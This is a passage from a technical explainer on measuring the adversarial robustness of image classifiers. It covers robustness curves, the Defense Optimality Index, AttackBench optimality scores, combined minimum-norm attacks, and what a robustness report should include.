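Scionis and colleagues propose a ranking that doesn't depend on choosing a budget. For each image, they take the largest distance that any of the tested models achieves. Their defence frontier is the robustness curve of an imaginary classifier that achieves all these distances. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its robustness curve divided by the area under the frontier.

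Since each area is a mean distance and the denominator is the same for every model, the index ranks models by their mean distance. Adding a new model to the comparison can lower the other models' scores, but can't change their order. Like the mean, the index can give similar scores to models whose accuracy differs greatly at a particular ε. If the ten-input and uniform classifiers were tested on the same ten inputs, the frontier's mean distance would be 1.34, and they would score 69% and 67% despite a 60-point difference in accuracy at ε = 0.5.

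Something similar happens with real models. In the table, Scionis and colleagues' strongest set of minimum-norm attacks supplies both the accuracy and the index, and each model has the name of its first author:

| Models | Norm and standard budget | Accuracy at that budget | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Maini, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 70.3% and 58.9% | 59.5% and 60.4% |
| Cui and Gowal, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 67.9% and 66.7% | 83.8% and 87.7% |
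| Rodriguez-Munoz and Chen, ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 54.1% and 45.3% | 75.0% and 74.1% |

Maini's network has a slightly larger mean distance than Wang's because it does better at larger perturbations, but its accuracy at the standard budget is more than 11 points lower. An index that doesn't use a single chosen budget still depends on how budgets are weighted. Mean distance gives equal weight to equal-length intervals of perturbation size, however distorted the images have become.

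### How close is the measured curve to the true one?

A high curve can mean a robust model or a weak attack. Nobody knows the true distances for large networks, but we can compare an attack with the best results from many attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) does this for 102 implementations of 20 attacks. It limits the number of queries each attack can make, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. It then keeps the smallest perturbation the attack found that causes an error, whether or not the attack would have returned it.

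For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance from any attack, and use these distances to draw the best known curve. They then draw a rectangle as high as the model's accuracy without attack and as wide as the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero, which we call ε₀. The attack's score on that model, its local optimality, is

local optimality = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the best known curve),

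with both areas measured up to ε₀. A score of 1 means the attack matches the best known curve, and 0 means it finds no errors before ε₀ on any image the model originally got right. The average over several models is the attack's global optimality.

On the ten-input classifier, ε₀ is 2 and the true curve has an area of 0.92, so the denominator is 1.08. An attack that doubles the distances of the two inputs at 0.3 but gets the rest right has an area of 0.98 and scores 1.02/1.08, or 0.94. An attack that never fools the classifier on the two inputs at 0.1 scores 0.65.

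But an attack that never fools the four inputs at distance 2 still scores 1.00, because the area stops at ε₀. Measured accuracy would then stay at 40% however large the perturbation. Papers should therefore report the curve with the score, and extend it beyond ε₀. On real data the largest distances are more spread out, so missing all of the most robust images would usually worsen the attack's score, but perhaps not by much.

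Very few of the attacks that Cinà and colleagues tested outperformed all their competitors. Different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results, and the tests revealed five programming errors. Adding a new attack to the comparison only requires running it on the existing models and updating the best known distances. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses these scores to choose attacks for robustness tests.

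#### Combining attacks

Since different attacks succeed on different images, Scionis and colleagues combine minimum-norm attacks within a total limit on queries. They start with no attacks and repeatedly give more queries to whichever attack most improves the average optimality score per extra query. They chose the combinations using 17 models and tested them on 13 others, and the scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points.

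Of the 4,000 queries per image in the ℓ∞ norm, the method gave 2,400 to APGD-min with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, 800 to the same attack with cross-entropy, and 800 to another minimum-norm attack. In the ℓ1 norm, it gave more queries to cross-entropy (1,900) than to the difference-of-logits-ratio loss (1,000), even though cross-entropy can miss some errors.

With 12,000 queries, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality score on all 13 test models in the ℓ1 norm, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the real curve is convex, these lines lie above it, so AutoAttack's score may be slightly too low. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, however, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 points more than the combinations, which matched or beat it on only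 five of the 13 models.

All the attacks in these combinations use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't faithfully evaluate defences that mask their gradients. A score near 1 shows that an attack is close to the best of its group, but every attack in the group may miss the same errors.

#### The same budget under different attacks

A robustness result can depend heavily on the attack. One defence that Dong and colleagues tested adds random noise inside the network. Its median distance was 0.018 under an iterated gradient attack and 0.293, about 16 times as large, under an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs.

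Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar effect in small MNIST networks. At the same nominal budget, an undefended network lost 23.2 points of accuracy under a single-step attack that moves every pixel by the full ε, and 5.5 points under one that moves only the pixel with the largest gradient by ε and the others by less. They conclude that tests of defences at the same ε may differ in difficulty. Both attacks stay within the same ℓ∞ budget, so the network's true robust accuracy is the same under both, and the second attack is simply weaker.

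### What to publish

The table lists what a robustness report should contain and the source of each recommendation. "Derivation" means that the recommendation follows from the formulas and worked examples in the earlier sections.

| Report | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and budgets, with a justification | The same ε allows different changes in different norms | Carlini and colleagues |
| Accuracy without attack | A defence may cost too much ordinary accuracy | Carlini and colleagues |
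| Attacks and all their settings | A weak attack raises the measured curve | Carlini and colleagues |
| The loss each attack maximises | Maximising cross-entropy can miss errors | Derivation |
| The curve, down to zero or its floor | Rankings change with the budget, and real plateaus usually end | Carlini, Dong, Risse and their colleagues |
| Median distance | It is a summary that a few huge distances can't dominate | Common practice; reason from derivation |
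| Number of test inputs and standard error | Small differences may be chance | Ordinary statistics |
| Loss for correct and wrong predictions separately | Errors supply nearly all the loss on a plateau | Derivation |
| Any rescaling of the logits | It changes the loss but not accuracy | Derivation |
| Margin quantiles for correct predictions | Shrinking margins can warn of new errors | Derivation |

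Dong and colleagues strongly advise researchers to use robustness curves as their main measure, not just as a supplement. They also plot accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. This can show that an attack needs more time, or that one defence takes longer to break than another even though both end at zero accuracy.

Carlini and colleagues also advise taking the worst result across all attacks for each input. Suppose one attack succeeds on four out of ten inputs, and another succeeds on three different ones. Reporting only the better attack gives an accuracy of 60%, but together the attacks succeed on seven inputs, so robust accuracy is at most 30%. For a curve of accuracy against perturbation size, the equivalent is to keep the smallest distance at which any attack succeeds for each input.

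Researchers who report an attack's success rate instead of accuracy need to say which inputs they count. Suppose a model gets 80% of unaltered images right and 40% right under attack. Dong and colleagues count only images that the model originally got right, so the attack's success rate would be 50%. Cinà and colleagues count every error, including those that need no perturbation, so the rate would be 60%.

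Testing a defence on perturbations larger than it was designed for is useful, but an error there doesn't refute the original claim. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a defence is claimed to be robust to ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5, so only an error within that limit would refute the claim.

#### Uncertainty from the test set

An accuracy of p measured on n randomly chosen inputs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 40% on 1,000 inputs, this is about 1.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 37% to 43%. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error falls to 0.5 points.

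Testing two classifiers on the same inputs measures the difference in their accuracy more precisely than testing them on separate inputs, because inputs on which both are right or both are wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose that, out of 1,000 inputs, only the first classifier stays correct on 50 and only the second stays correct on 30. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.9. With a separate set of 1,000 inputs for each classifier and accuracies near 40%, the standard error would be about 2.2.

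These figures account only for the choice of test inputs, not for errors that the attack missed. Missed errors can only make the measured accuracy too high.

#### Reporting the loss

Separating the loss on wrong predictions from the loss on correct ones makes the ten-input classifier's plateau much easier to understand:

| ε | Accuracy | Mean loss, wrong | Mean loss, correct | Smallest margin, correct |
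|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 1.38 | 0.00000004 | 17 |
| 1 | 40% | 8.00 | 0.00005 | 10 |
| 1.9 | 40% | 17.00 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 2 | 0% | 11.08 | none left | none left |

The margins of the correct predictions shrink from 17 to 1 before accuracy falls, so they show that the plateau is about to end, which the loss on wrong predictions does not. On a real test set, the 5th percentile and median of the margins are more useful than the smallest margin, which depends on a single input. The margins should come from an attack that tries to reduce them, because a cross-entropy attack may leave them larger than such an attack would. Margins also scale with the logits, so comparing them between models requires a common scale.

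In the last row, the mean loss on wrong predictions is 11.08 at ε = 2, down from about 18 just before, although no input's loss has decreased. The mean falls because four new errors, each with a loss of 0.69, have joined the group. To avoid misreading such a drop, a report can give the size of each group or track the loss on the inputs that were already wrong at some fixed budget.

### What a full curve costs

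In 2020, Risse and colleagues listed computing time as a limitation of robustness curves, since accurate distances for large networks require strong attacks on every input. The extra computation is now smaller, at least for the models that Scionis and colleagues tested. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image on the 13 test models, and the most robust models required the most queries. The 12,000-query combination produces a whole curve with less than twice as many queries as AutoAttack used on the most robust model, but about 60 times as many as it used on the weakest.

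A smaller combination with 4,000 queries came close to the best known ℓ∞ curve, with an average optimality score of 99.29%, compared with 99.57% for 12,000 queries. Scionis and colleagues suggest using this smaller combination to reject weak models early. Further queries can only lower a model's curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries lies entirely below an established model's curve after 12,000, the new model can't overtake the established one in this evaluation. This doesn't quite prove that the new model is less robust, because the established model's curve is also an upper bound, and a different attack might lower it further.

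A fixed budget is useful even when full curves are practical to compute. If everyone reports accuracy at 8/255 under the same attack, readers can compare models from different papers, and developers can't choose the budget that makes their own model look best. It makes sense to keep that number for leaderboards and publish each input's estimated distance to error with it. For 1,000 test images, that adds only 1,000 numbers, which anyone can use to calculate accuracy at another budget or the mean and median distance. If a later attack finds a smaller perturbation for some of the images, its author can replace those entries and redraw the curve.
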